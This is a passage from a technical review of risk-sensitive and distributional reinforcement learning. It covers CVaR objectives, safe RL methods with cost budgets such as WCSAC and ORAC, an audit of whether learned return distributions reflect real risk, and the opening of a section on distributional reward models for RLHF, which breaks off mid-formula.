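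The researchers could not reproduce the results in the table without *stock editing*, which also answers Lim and Malik's worry about experience. Events in Pong do not depend on the stock, so the agent can take a stored sequence of play, give it a different starting stock, and recalculate the later stocks. It can then use one real experience to learn about many thresholds.

### More than one threshold

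CVaR considers only the worst outcomes. A designer who wants to protect those without ignoring the rest can use a *spectral risk measure*, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. One such measure gives half the weight to the mean and half to the CVaR at 0.5. Under this measure, always taking the 3 in the coin game scores 4.25, always gambling scores 4.5, and gambling only after a 0 scores 5.

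*Beyond CVaR* (2025), by Moghimi and Ku, uses return distributions to find policies that are best by a static spectral measure. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe the method as a form of policy iteration with a stock. Each CVaR in the mixture has its own threshold, so the agent minimises a weighted average of several shortfalls instead of a single one. The function f bends at each threshold, so lost points are penalised more heavily as the total falls past each one. *Beyond CVaR* contrasts this with Lim and Malik's method, which relies on a best policy that needs no stock.

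### Why CVaR policy gradients waste good episodes

When a policy-gradient method optimises static CVaR, the threshold formula gives the direction in which to adjust the policy:

−(1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0) × ∇ log π]

where b is the α-quantile of the return and ∇ log π is the change that would make the episode's actions more likely. Any episode that reaches the threshold has no shortfall, so its weight is 0. At α = 0.05, about 950 of every 1,000 episodes contribute nothing except a better estimate of b. An excellent episode has the same weight as one that only just reached the threshold.

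The formula also explains the "blindness to success" in Greenberg and colleagues' maze. Once the worst episodes all had the same return, the threshold equalled that return, so every shortfall was 0.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) addresses the waste by building the policy as a mixture. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, mention other remedies, such as capping high rewards, and add that most of these methods search only among policies that depend on the current state. In the coin game, if the state does not show the coin, such a search can't score above 3, however efficiently it uses its episodes.

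### Paying the agent along the way

Bäuerle and Ott's formulation has a related weakness. All rewards are 0 until the end, when the agent learns its shortfall, so it gets no feedback along the way about which actions helped. In endless tasks, it never learns the shortfall. Muni and colleagues proved that if the values are restricted to a bounded range, as they usually are in practical learning algorithms, the updates then converge to 0 everywhere, which gives the agent no basis for choosing an action.

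Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for the shortfall that it has just removed:

new reward = min(c + R, 0) − min(c, 0)

With a stock of −8 in the coin game, a coin of 5 leaves the agent 3 short of the threshold. All of the 3 would count, but so would only 3 of the 8 from winning the gamble, because the rest lies above the threshold. The gamble is therefore worth 1.5 on average, so the agent takes the 3. After a coin of 0, the whole 8 counts, so the gamble is worth 4 on average, and the agent gambles because that is more than 3.

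The new updates converge from any bounded starting values, at the usual rate γ. They also need to cover only a limited range of stock. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, nothing changes once the stock is below −100 or above 100. This limit weakens the old objection that tracking past reward requires an unlimited range, and it lets Muni and colleagues use a simple grid. They solve the problem for every starting stock, and so for every CVaR level, in a single run.

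The same reward follows from a general formula that Ávila Pires and colleagues had published a year earlier for turning goals of this kind into ordinary reinforcement learning. With the stock in its state and the new reward, an agent can maximise static CVaR by learning only expected values. The stock therefore repairs the per-step rule, and learning the return distribution is optional. A distribution still lets the designer score one policy by several goals without learning new values for each. In tasks of limited length, it can also handle some goals that are not averages, such as requiring that the return never be negative.

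## Cautious agents in driving, flight and other safety tasks

The agents described so far measure good and bad outcomes on one scale, the return, so the designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a collision. Many safety tasks use two totals instead, so the designer doesn't have to make that decision. The reward measures how well the agent does its job, and a separate *cost* counts unsafe events, such as each step a robot spends in a hazardous area. The designer sets a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest mean return among those whose mean cost stays within d.

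A limit on the mean cost still allows rare disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at 0.1, here the mean of the highest 10% of costs, is 100. An agent that learns the distribution of the cost can limit the CVaR instead of the mean.

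### The worst-case soft actor-critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, added such a limit to soft actor-critic. A designer could learn one distribution for the reward and another for the cost, but WCSAC learns only the second. Its reward critic predicts a mean, Q(s, a), as usual. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and stores the reward and the cost along with the states and the action.
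2. The reward critic and the safety critic each move towards a bootstrapped target.
3. The agent computes Γ(s, a), the CVaR of future cost, from the safety critic's distribution.
4. The actor shifts towards actions with a high Q(s, a) − κΓ(s, a), while keeping some randomness. The *safety weight* κ sets how much the cost matters.
5. If Γ is above the budget, κ rises. If Γ is below it, κ falls, and the actor can pay more attention to reward.

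The 2021 version assumes that future cost follows a bell curve. The safety critic learns the mean and variance, and the CVaR follows from a formula:

Γ = mean + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) × standard deviation

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At α = 0.1, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already computed CVaR directly from a distributional critic, for an agent that receives its risk level as an input.

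The bell curve can badly underestimate a long tail. The policy in the example above has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives about 63 when the true value is 100. A longer paper by Yang, Simão and colleagues, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), therefore added a version that learns the cost distribution with IQN. This version samples quantile levels between 1 − α and 1 and averages the corresponding costs.

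Both versions limit the discounted cost from each state onwards, rather than the static CVaR of an episode's total cost. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the method converts a budget of 25 into a discounted budget of 2.5, assuming that costs are spread evenly over the episode. Twenty-five unsafe steps in a row add about 22 to the discounted cost if they start now, but only 0.15 if they start 500 steps later. The agent also ignores costs it has already incurred.

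### Results on navigation tasks

In the first test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without driving through a hazard. The budget was 15, and the results cover 300 episodes from three training runs.

| Agent | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, limit on CVaR at 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
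| WCSAC, limit on CVaR at 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limit on CVaR at 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its mean cost had a worse tail than the agent with no limit, and almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. The most cautious WCSAC agent kept even its worst tenth within the limit, and it gave up little return on a task where random actions score −20.

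The 2022 paper used harder tasks, with a budget of 25 and ten training runs per task. In PointGoal the robot must avoid several hazards, and in CarButton a car must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles.

| Agent | PointGoal: return | PointGoal: CVaR of cost at 0.5 | CarButton: return | CarButton: CVaR of cost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28.9 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 247.1 |
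| Bell curve, limit on CVaR at 0.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| Quantiles, limit on the mean | 15.5 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 32.3 |
| Quantiles, limit on CVaR at 0.5 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

The bell-curve version broke its limit on both tasks. Its safety weight soon settled at a small value, which suggests that its critic wrongly rated the policy as safe. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of WCSAC, because the weight depends on the critic's estimate of risk, and the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. The quantile version stayed within its limit, but in CarButton it did so by making almost no progress on the task.

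### When caution stops the search

An agent can also fail to find a safe solution when one exists. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, added costs to the guarded maze that Greenberg and colleagues had used. The short route cost 2, or 20 if the guard was there, and the long route always cost 4. The limit on the CVaR of the cost at 0.05 was 5, so only the long route was acceptable. WCSAC learned to take the long route in six of ten training runs when the guard was present in 15% of episodes, but in only three when it was present in 10%. WCSAC could get stuck taking neither route, and McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long one.

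Their own agent, ORAC, trains several critics and uses the differences between them to measure its epistemic uncertainty. While gathering experience, it shifts its actions towards those that look best under a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the CVaR of the cost, but the policy it learns stays cautious. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs in one set and eight of ten in the other.

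Another test of ORAC involved managing a building's energy for a simulated month with random power cuts. The reward penalised demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measured discomfort. ORAC and WCSAC both kept the CVaR of the cost at 0.05 to about 700, within the budget of 720, and ORAC had the better mean reward, −1,299 against −1,418. An agent with a limit on mean cost scored −606, but its CVaR was 861. Preparing for the worst months therefore greatly reduced the reward, even with better exploration.

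Tetteh and Fleming found tasks on which no method they tried could control the tail of the cost distribution. On three navigation tasks, five standard algorithms that limit mean cost had a CVaR at 0.1 between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The researchers then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal, including a quantile critic with a CVaR penalty. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the tail stayed far above the budget.

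They had more success with simulated running and walking robots, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit. An agent adapted from ORAC kept the CVaR of its cost, at level 0.1, within the budget in every training run on three of the four robots. But a version that penalised the mean cost was just as safe on the two robots where they tested it, so focusing on the tail was unnecessary there. Their bell-curve version of WCSAC was safe in every run on two of the four robots. On one of these, the four-legged Ant, it had a mean return of −683, compared with 2,656 for the agent adapted from ORAC.

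Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail when it can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were rare or absent in their navigation tasks, possibly in part because training was short. On an easier version of PointGoal, with a limit of 10, McCarthy and colleagues reduced the CVaR of the cost at 0.5 to 8.9 with almost no loss of return. They trained for five million steps instead of one million, used shorter episodes, and measured the worst half of episodes instead of the worst tenth.

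### Driving and flight

A car at a junction where a building blocks the view faces aleatoric uncertainty, because another car may or may not be coming. It may also face epistemic uncertainty, if its training never covered the situation. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) separates the two by training several quantile networks, each on a different random resample of the experience. The spread of returns that each network predicts indicates the aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks indicates the epistemic uncertainty.

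Suppose ten networks all predict that pulling out returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 otherwise, like action B in the earlier examples. They agree, so the risk comes from chance. If nine networks instead predict 10 with certainty and one predicts −30 with certainty, the average distribution is the same, but the networks disagree, and more data could show which prediction is right.

At junctions with blocked views, the trained agent could use the first kind of uncertainty to balance risk against time. It could use the second to recognise situations outside its training. The method also includes a criterion for identifying decisions too uncertain to accept, which a car could hand to a simple fallback, such as braking. This helps only if the fallback is safe in the unfamiliar situation, and braking in the middle of a junction may not be.

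Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, applied caution to the reward instead of a separate cost. Their agents moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation II to follow pitch and roll commands. The researchers trained ten agents with each of three methods: ordinary soft actor-critic, its distributional version (DSAC), and DSAC with Wang's rule at −0.5. That setting would raise the weight on action B's loss from 0.10 to about 0.22.

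| | Ordinary | DSAC, neutral | DSAC, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −149 | −122 | −118 |
| Standard deviation of return | 177 | 32 | 31 |
| Tracking error | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The improvement in the mean could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3), but the drop in the standard deviation is unlikely to be. Nearly all of that drop came from the distributional critic, since the risk-neutral version showed a similar drop.

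A separate test showed the effect of caution by using commands that pushed the aircraft towards a stall. When the commanded pitch reached 45°, which the aircraft could not hold, the neutral agent raised the nose further, began to oscillate and lost height. The cautious agent did not follow the command and kept climbing steadily, though it received a lower return. It avoided a region where its critic predicted widely varying returns. It had not learned a rule against stalling, because the reward measured only tracking errors. Seres and colleagues argue that this behaviour protects against gaps in the agent's knowledge as well as chance, but a critic will not necessarily predict a wide spread of returns in unfamiliar conditions.

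### Differences between patients

In medicine, a treatment policy can do well on average but poorly for some patients. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, address this for high blood pressure. They group patients by their risk of cardiovascular disease and learn a categorical return distribution for each patient. The patient with the highest mean return in each group becomes the reference. Further training penalises the gap between the two most different distributions in the group, and a final step moves the other patients' distributions to within a set tolerance of the reference.

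The method still chooses treatments by their mean, so it makes similar patients' outcomes more alike without being cautious about any one patient's risk. Chen and Marrero call their penalty a 2-Wasserstein distance, but their formula is the Cramér distance. In their study of a large part of the US adult population, the method increased quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) and made them more consistent than the other reinforcement learning methods did. Measuring health outcomes is essential because pulling one patient's predicted distribution towards another's can make the prediction look better without improving the treatment.

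### Risks missing from the training

A CVaR objective needs outcomes that vary. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose which parts of New Zealand's seas to protect, 50 map cells at a time, up to a total of 17,000. They compared PPO with an ordinary critic, PPO with an IQN critic, and a third version that used the IQN critic but trained only on the worst quarter of episodes. The table shows the projected status of 583 species.

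| Agent | Least concern | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| PPO | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO with IQN | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| PPO with IQN and CVaR | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The IQN critic moved ten more species into the safest category, but training took 43 hours instead of 19. An older method that improves the policy by trial and error, without a critic, did slightly better, with 545 species in that category after 58 hours.

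The researchers conclude that the CVaR objective improved nothing. Their counts are more mixed. With CVaR, fewer species were classed as near threatened or vulnerable, but two more were classed as endangered. These differences are weak evidence either way, because each result comes from one training run and the CVaR agent trained on twice as many episodes per update.

They did not come from protection against bad luck. The simulator drew a new pattern of environmental disturbance for each episode, but each trained agent's counts were identical across all ten test draws, so its worst quarter of outcomes was the same as its average. The disturbances were mild, and every episode followed the same climate scenario, so the agent could not learn to guard against a harsher climate.

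A cost signal can leave out harms in the same way. For the running and walking robots, the cost records only excess speed, so a robot that falls over while moving slowly stays within any budget. In PointGoal and CarButton, an unsafe step costs 1 however serious the accident. The limit also doesn't cover accidents during training. Yang and colleagues and McCarthy and colleagues both aim for a safe final policy, but their agents may exceed the budget many times while learning it.

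## Does the learned spread show real risk?

Every cautious agent in the last three sections relies on the bad end of a learned distribution. Researchers usually test such agents by the returns or costs they get, which doesn't establish whether the agents' predictions were right. An agent that acts only on the mean can score well with a badly shaped distribution. The few researchers who have compared learned distributions with actual outcomes have found anything from good agreement to none.

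### How the shape goes wrong

The learned distribution can show risk that isn't real because the agent's policy changes during training. Suppose the old policy always got a return of 2 from some state and the new one always gets 6. A categorical estimate that has moved halfway to the new target gives each return a probability of one half, which looks like a gamble even though neither policy's return is random. Storing the distribution in a limited form adds further errors, such as C51's blurring and the false return of 20 in the earlier two-state example.

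Some methods also miss real risk because they average quantiles. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the return is always 0 or to one where it is always 10. If the agent trains each quantile on the matching quantile of whichever next state it reaches, it can learn the average, 5, for every quantile, which gives the correct mean but shows no risk.

Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found this problem in one version of their own agent. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same weakness in FlowIQN, a critic that uses a flow, as DFPO does. The agent would need to see several next states for the same state and action, because drawing more returns from the same next state does not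 help.

Théate and colleagues extend this explanation to QR-DQN and IQN, but it fits them poorly because those agents compare every estimate with every target. In this example, their quantiles would move towards 0 and 10. The smoothed loss, which pulls quantiles together when returns are small, may better explain their errors.

Hidden information causes a different problem. Suppose a machine always pays 10 if it works and −30 if it is broken, and one machine in ten is broken. An agent that can't tell which kind it faces should predict both outcomes, even though the machine's condition already determines the result. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that learns a return distribution for each *belief*, the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible hidden states. If there is only one best policy, the method's updates converge to that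 policy's return distribution. An agent that sees only the current screen may have to make the same prediction for situations with very different risks.

Lack of experience can widen the distribution too. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) showed in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of a network's quantiles mixes randomness in the environment with uncertainty due to limited training data. In an unfamiliar state, the quantiles may be far apart simply because training has not constrained them.

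### Comparisons with simulated returns

Théate and colleagues built a 7 × 7 grid world with random moves and rewards, then simulated an optimal policy many times to estimate its true return distributions. C51, QR-DQN, IQN and FQF (a relative of IQN that also learns which quantile levels to use) all found an optimal policy. In the state the researchers plotted, C51 roughly reproduced the true distribution and its separate peaks, but the other three, which learn quantiles, did not. The researchers advise against using these quantile agents for risk-aware policies, though they compared the distributions only by eye and in one small environment.

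Groom and colleagues froze a policy for a simulated robotics task, trained several critics to predict its returns, and compared the predictions with simulated returns for 1,578 state-action pairs. C51 was the most accurate, with a typical 2-Wasserstein error of 12.2, compared with 16.4 and 16.7 for the quantile critics CODAC and IQN, 18.6 for FlowIQN, and 54.2 for Value Flows, an older flow critic. The ranking doesn't establish whether an error of 12.2 is small enough for decisions about risk.

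In a separate test, the same researchers trained critics on simulated returns instead of bootstrapped targets. IQN and C51 then chose correctly in every state where the right choice depended on the 90th percentile. Both can therefore learn a distribution's shape from good targets.

However, more accurate distributions did not always go with better performance. Value Flows had by far the largest errors with the frozen policy, but it had the highest average success rate on one of the eight groups of tasks in the main comparison.

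### Prasad's audit

Predictions that are accurate on average could still be wrong in the states that matter most to a cautious agent, where its predictions differ most in risk. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, therefore looked for states where an agent's predictions imply that its top two actions trade off risk, and checked whether they really do.

The search uses the *excess Wasserstein gap*, the part of the distance between two return distributions that the difference in their means cannot explain:

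excess = W₁(A, B) − |mean of A − mean of B|

For actions A (a sure 5) and B (usually 10 but sometimes −30), the distance is 8 and the means differ by 1, so the excess is 7. If one action were at least as good as the other at every quantile, the excess would be 0, and cautious and bold agents could agree on it. Prasad calls a prediction with a large excess a "claim". In that case, each action is better over a substantial part of the distribution, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

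The audit of each agent then runs as follows.

1. Prasad ranks states by the excess in the agent's predictions and selects 49 of them, 14 from the top 2% and 35 from the rest.
2. At each selected state, a saved copy of the game lets Prasad try each of the two actions 2,000 times, with the agent's policy playing on afterwards.
3. Prasad computes the excess from these real returns and resamples them to find how far it could be off by chance. If the agent's claim is larger than this margin allows at 95% confidence, Prasad counts it as refuted.
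4. Prasad also shuffles the returns between the two actions to see how large an excess chance alone would produce. A claim counts as confirmed only if the real excess is clearly larger.

Both safeguards matter because the excess can never be negative, so random error makes it positive even when two actions are identical. This false excess grows as the number of restarts falls. Prasad's analysis of this noise floor found a real drawback to using fewer samples. Testing many states is also risky, because 49 separate tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average. Prasad therefore used a correction that aims to keep false findings to a tenth of all findings.

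The audit covered 33 training runs on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each game had five QR-DQN runs, three C51 runs and three IQN runs. Across the three kinds of agent, Prasad refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest claims and could confirm almost none. The table gives the results for C51 and IQN. Its last column shows how closely the claimed excess followed the real one (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation).

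| Agent and game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, other states | Confirmed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51, Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0 of 147 | 0.02 |
| C51, Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0 of 147 | 0.05 |
| C51, Asterix | 57% | 5% | 0 of 147 | −0.11 |
| IQN, Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0 of 147 | 0.08 |
| IQN, Seaquest | 79% | 7% | 0 of 147 | −0.11 |
| IQN, Asterix | 40% | 8% | 0 of 147 | −0.08 |

The clearest errors come from Breakout states where the agent has already missed the ball. All 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet QR-DQN predicted wide distributions with an excess of up to 0.44. These states made up 14 of QR-DQN's 70 strongest predictions in Breakout. More often, the two actions' real distributions were indistinguishable in the audit, but the agent predicted a trade-off between them.

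Most claims further down the ranking were too small to disprove, so their low refutation rates do not mean that they were more accurate. When Prasad assigned claims of the same sizes to states without regard to the truth, the pattern of refutations was similar. Ranking by size also favours errors, because an unusually large error can be enough to put a state at the top.

To check whether the audit could confirm real trade-offs between actions, Prasad built a small grid world that contained them. The agent's estimates there were too small but mostly in the right order, and their correlation with the real excess was 0.92. In another version, where the trade-offs were close to the smallest the audit could detect, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real ones, and the correlation was 0.89. The same kind of network and the same tests can therefore find risk when it is present, at least in a simple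 environment.

### Does the agent's advice help?

A wrong claim matters only if it leads to a worse decision. Prasad took the states with the strongest claims and kept those where the two actions clearly differed in real CVaR. The next table compares choosing actions by the agent's predicted CVaR at 0.1 with choosing them by its predicted mean. Regret is the average real CVaR the agent loses by not always choosing the safer action.

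| Agent and game | States | Safer choice, by CVaR | Safer choice, by mean | Regret, by CVaR | Regret, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

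Choosing actions by QR-DQN's predicted CVaR would have avoided most of the real risk in Breakout, but in Seaquest it would have done worse than choosing at random. IQN chose the safer action 79% of the time in Breakout, compared with 42% for the mean, but it was at chance level in Seaquest and worse than the mean in Asterix. Prasad found no general rule, applicable across games, for predicting when these predictions would help.

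The samples are small. C51's deficit in Breakout is only one state out of 17, though its regret was much higher. QR-DQN's result in Seaquest has a p-value of 0.045, which is unremarkable among so many comparisons. But at a CVaR level of 0.25, QR-DQN fell to 24% correct, with a p-value of 0.0008. This second result is hard to dismiss, even though several states come from the same trained network and so are not fully independent.

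### Why the repairs failed

More training did not make QR-DQN's strongest claims more accurate. In three Breakout runs, Prasad refuted 81% of them after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the agent's score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, claims from agents with higher scores were no more accurate. Prasad also checked strong claims against other agents trained on the same game with different random seeds. Those agents typically reproduced only 3.8% of a claim's size, though they should have found the same risk if it were really in the game. Prasad concludes that the spread comes from the training process, including targets from a changing policy, projection and noise in the optimisation.

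When QR-DQN was trained to maximise CVaR at 0.25, 88–98% of the strongest claims were still refuted and none were confirmed. This is unsurprising, because the CVaR objective changes which action is used to compute the next target but provides no better information about that action's risk. The agent may even favour actions whose worst returns the network has overestimated, because the error makes them look safer.

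Prasad also trained ensembles of five networks on shared experience and averaged their quantiles. This reduced the share of refuted claims from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. It also produced eight confirmed claims, all in Breakout. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks but keeps those they share. Even if the errors were independent, averaging five networks would reduce the typical error only by a factor of about 2.2, so many large errors would remain for the ranking to pick out.

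*Recalibration* adjusts a trained agent's claims using known outcomes. Prasad fitted the best correction that never reverses the order of two claims, then tested it on new states. In the grid worlds, the corrected claims covered 98–99% of the real trade-offs, and none were refuted. On MinAtar, the only correction that reduced refutations shrank the strongest claims to 12–22% of their original size, and the corrected claims no longer identified any real trade-off.

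Prasad concludes from this that the learned spread has no usable information about the true risk, which goes a little too far. If a game has almost no real trade-offs, a good correction should shrink every claim towards zero, so the result doesn't show whether the spread lacked information or there was nothing to predict. QR-DQN's success in Breakout also suggests that its low quantiles contained some useful information there.

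Prasad also trained the same network directly on the true distributions, and it could fit them, which ruled out the network's design as the cause. This agrees with Groom and colleagues' results for IQN and C51 and indicates that the cause is how the agents learn from their own predictions.

### How far the audit reaches

The audit has a single author, and its main evidence comes from three small games with little real risk of the kind it measures. It therefore shows much more convincingly that agents predict risk that isn't there than that they miss real risk. A game with frequent, large gambles might train the same agents to predict risk well, as the grid worlds did.

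Restarting a saved game also restores its whole state, including anything the agent can't see. So some of the refuted claims could reflect reasonable uncertainty about hidden information, like the broken machine above. Such uncertainty can't explain much of the disagreement between seeds, because those agents see the same games and should be uncertain about the same things.

The evidence from full-size Atari games comes from two pretrained QR-DQN agents, one for Breakout and one for Seaquest. In Breakout, Prasad refuted all 14 of the strongest claims and none of the other 35. In Seaquest, the claims were so small, averaging 0.021 against a noise floor of 0.03, that only two of the 14 could be refuted. Both agents had trained without random action repeats, so the spread they predicted could not have come from such repeats. Prasad says an Atari agent trained with them still needs to be tested.

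Apart from the CVaR-trained QR-DQN, the audited agents followed policies that maximise the mean. Prasad argues that methods like those of Keramati and colleagues and Lim and Malik, which take CVaR from raw learned distributions, will act on false risks in critical states. Some agents using those methods nevertheless had better outcomes in their own tests. The audit does not overturn those results, but it makes it unwise to accept an agent's own CVaR prediction as evidence that the agent is safe.

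### Separating chance from ignorance

If part of the learned spread is ignorance, an agent could try to measure that part and remove it. Clements and colleagues do this by training two extra quantile networks with different random starting points and comparing them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are their estimates of the i-th quantile, then

ignorance = ½ × the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

chance = the covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ

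The covariance is large when both networks place their low quantiles well below the mean and their high ones well above it. Suppose one network has quantiles of 0 and 10 and the other has 4 and 6. The ignorance is ½ × 16 = 8 and the chance is 5. The networks' variances are 25 and 1, which average 13, the sum of ignorance and chance. An agent that used one network's variance as its measure of chance would therefore overestimate chance on average.

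The UA-DQN agent lowers an action's value in proportion to the uncertainty due to chance, and adds random noise in proportion to the uncertainty due to ignorance so that it explores unfamiliar actions. In a test on a small grid, a safe route always returned 4. A route along a cliff had a mean return of 4.8, but a gust of wind could knock the agent off with probability 0.05. An agent that used one network's variance took longer to settle on the safe route than one that used the covariance, and it fell more often over 30 training runs.

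UA-DQN also scored significantly higher than QR-DQN on MinAtar, but the version tested there ignored risk and used only the estimate of ignorance. The evidence that separating ignorance from chance improves caution therefore comes from one tiny grid. The method also requires the two extra networks' errors to be independent, but both networks learn from the targets that QR-DQN uses. A false spread in those targets would appear in both, and the method would count it as chance. It may therefore not remove the errors in Prasad's audit.

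Later work does not always separate ignorance from chance. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies distributional critics to electricity networks. It measures ignorance by how far each critic's distribution is from the ensemble's average distribution, and chance by the average variance of the individual distributions, which is 13 in the example above. By Clements and colleagues' definition, that average still includes ignorance.

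*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it treats the return distribution as a measure of its ignorance. Suppose action B's possible loss is 3,000 instead of 30, so its mean is −291. An agent that draws one return for each action and takes the action with the higher draw will still choose B over a guaranteed 5 nine times out of ten. More data will never correct this, because the agent mistakes randomness in the returns for uncertainty it should explore. An agent that needs to be cautious can make similarly harmful decisions if it treats its ignorance as a measure of risk.

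Estimating both kinds of uncertainty at once is also difficult in practice. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* adds noise to the training of its reward critics so that they represent a range of plausible predictions. Adding noise to its quantile critic for costs made that critic unstable, with inaccurate CVaR estimates and broken safety limits, so the final method uses a single cost critic with ordinary training. Evidential methods train one network instead of several, and that network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its possible predictions. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them as one way to separate the two uncertainties. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) combines them with calibrated quantiles to guide exploration, a combination Prasad has not audited.

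### Intervals that contain the return as often as promised

Another approach does not change the learned distribution but measures how wrong it tends to be. *Conformal prediction* does this with data held back from training. If 90% of the held-back predictions are within 7 of the actual outcome, the method gives a new outcome a 90% chance of being within 7 of its prediction. A poor model produces a wider interval, but the 90% guarantee still holds, provided that the new case is like the held-back ones.

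Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted conformal prediction to returns in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*. This is difficult because an agent never observes the complete return of an endless task, and because successive states in an episode are not independent. Their method handles both problems in the following steps.

1. Train a quantile learner on part of the data, for a fixed policy.
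2. For each held-back state, add up the next k rewards and complete the total with a random draw from the learned distribution k steps later.
3. Record how far this total lies from the predicted mean.
4. Choose held-back cases at random, favouring those most like the states where the policy will start, and find the error that covers the required share of them.
5. Repeat the choice many times and combine the resulting intervals.

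If the data came from a different policy, the method also favours sequences of actions that the new policy would be likely to take.

The guarantee weakens when these weights or the learned distribution are inaccurate. With perfect weights and a large held-back sample, the shortfall below the promised coverage is at most

√(2Lγᵏ × W)

where W is the learned distribution's expected largest 1-Wasserstein error over all states and L is the highest density that any true return distribution reaches. With L = 0.2, W = 0.05 and γ = 0.8, a promised 90% could fall to 77% for k = 1 and 82% for k = 5. A larger k relies more on real rewards, but it makes the intervals wider and the weights harder to estimate.

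In simulations of a two-state task and a continuous one, the intervals contained the return close to 90% of the time, whether or not the policy had changed. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained it less often than they should have. Gan and colleagues also used the method to correct a different kind of estimate on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, and the result was again close to 90%.

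These intervals are more trustworthy than raw quantiles, but they would be of little use to an agent choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The 90% coverage is guaranteed only on average over starting states, so it could be lower in dangerous ones. The version that Gan and colleagues tested also adds the same margin of error to every state's predicted mean, so its intervals are equally wide for safe and risky states. Their framework allows other error scores that would preserve differences in risk, but it evaluates a fixed policy, and they leave its use in improving policies to future work.

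## Reward models that predict a distribution, 2023 to 2026

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether advice is helpful. When no such check exists, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers roughly as people would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Most reward models give each answer a single number. Since 2023, researchers have built some that predict a distribution of scores, often with the categorical and quantile methods developed for returns. These reward models predict how people will rate a finished answer, whereas the distributional critics described earlier predict how an unfinished one will turn out.

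### How RLHF works

RLHF usually begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns a score r for each answer from these choices, using the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

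Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's policy π to maximise

mean of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

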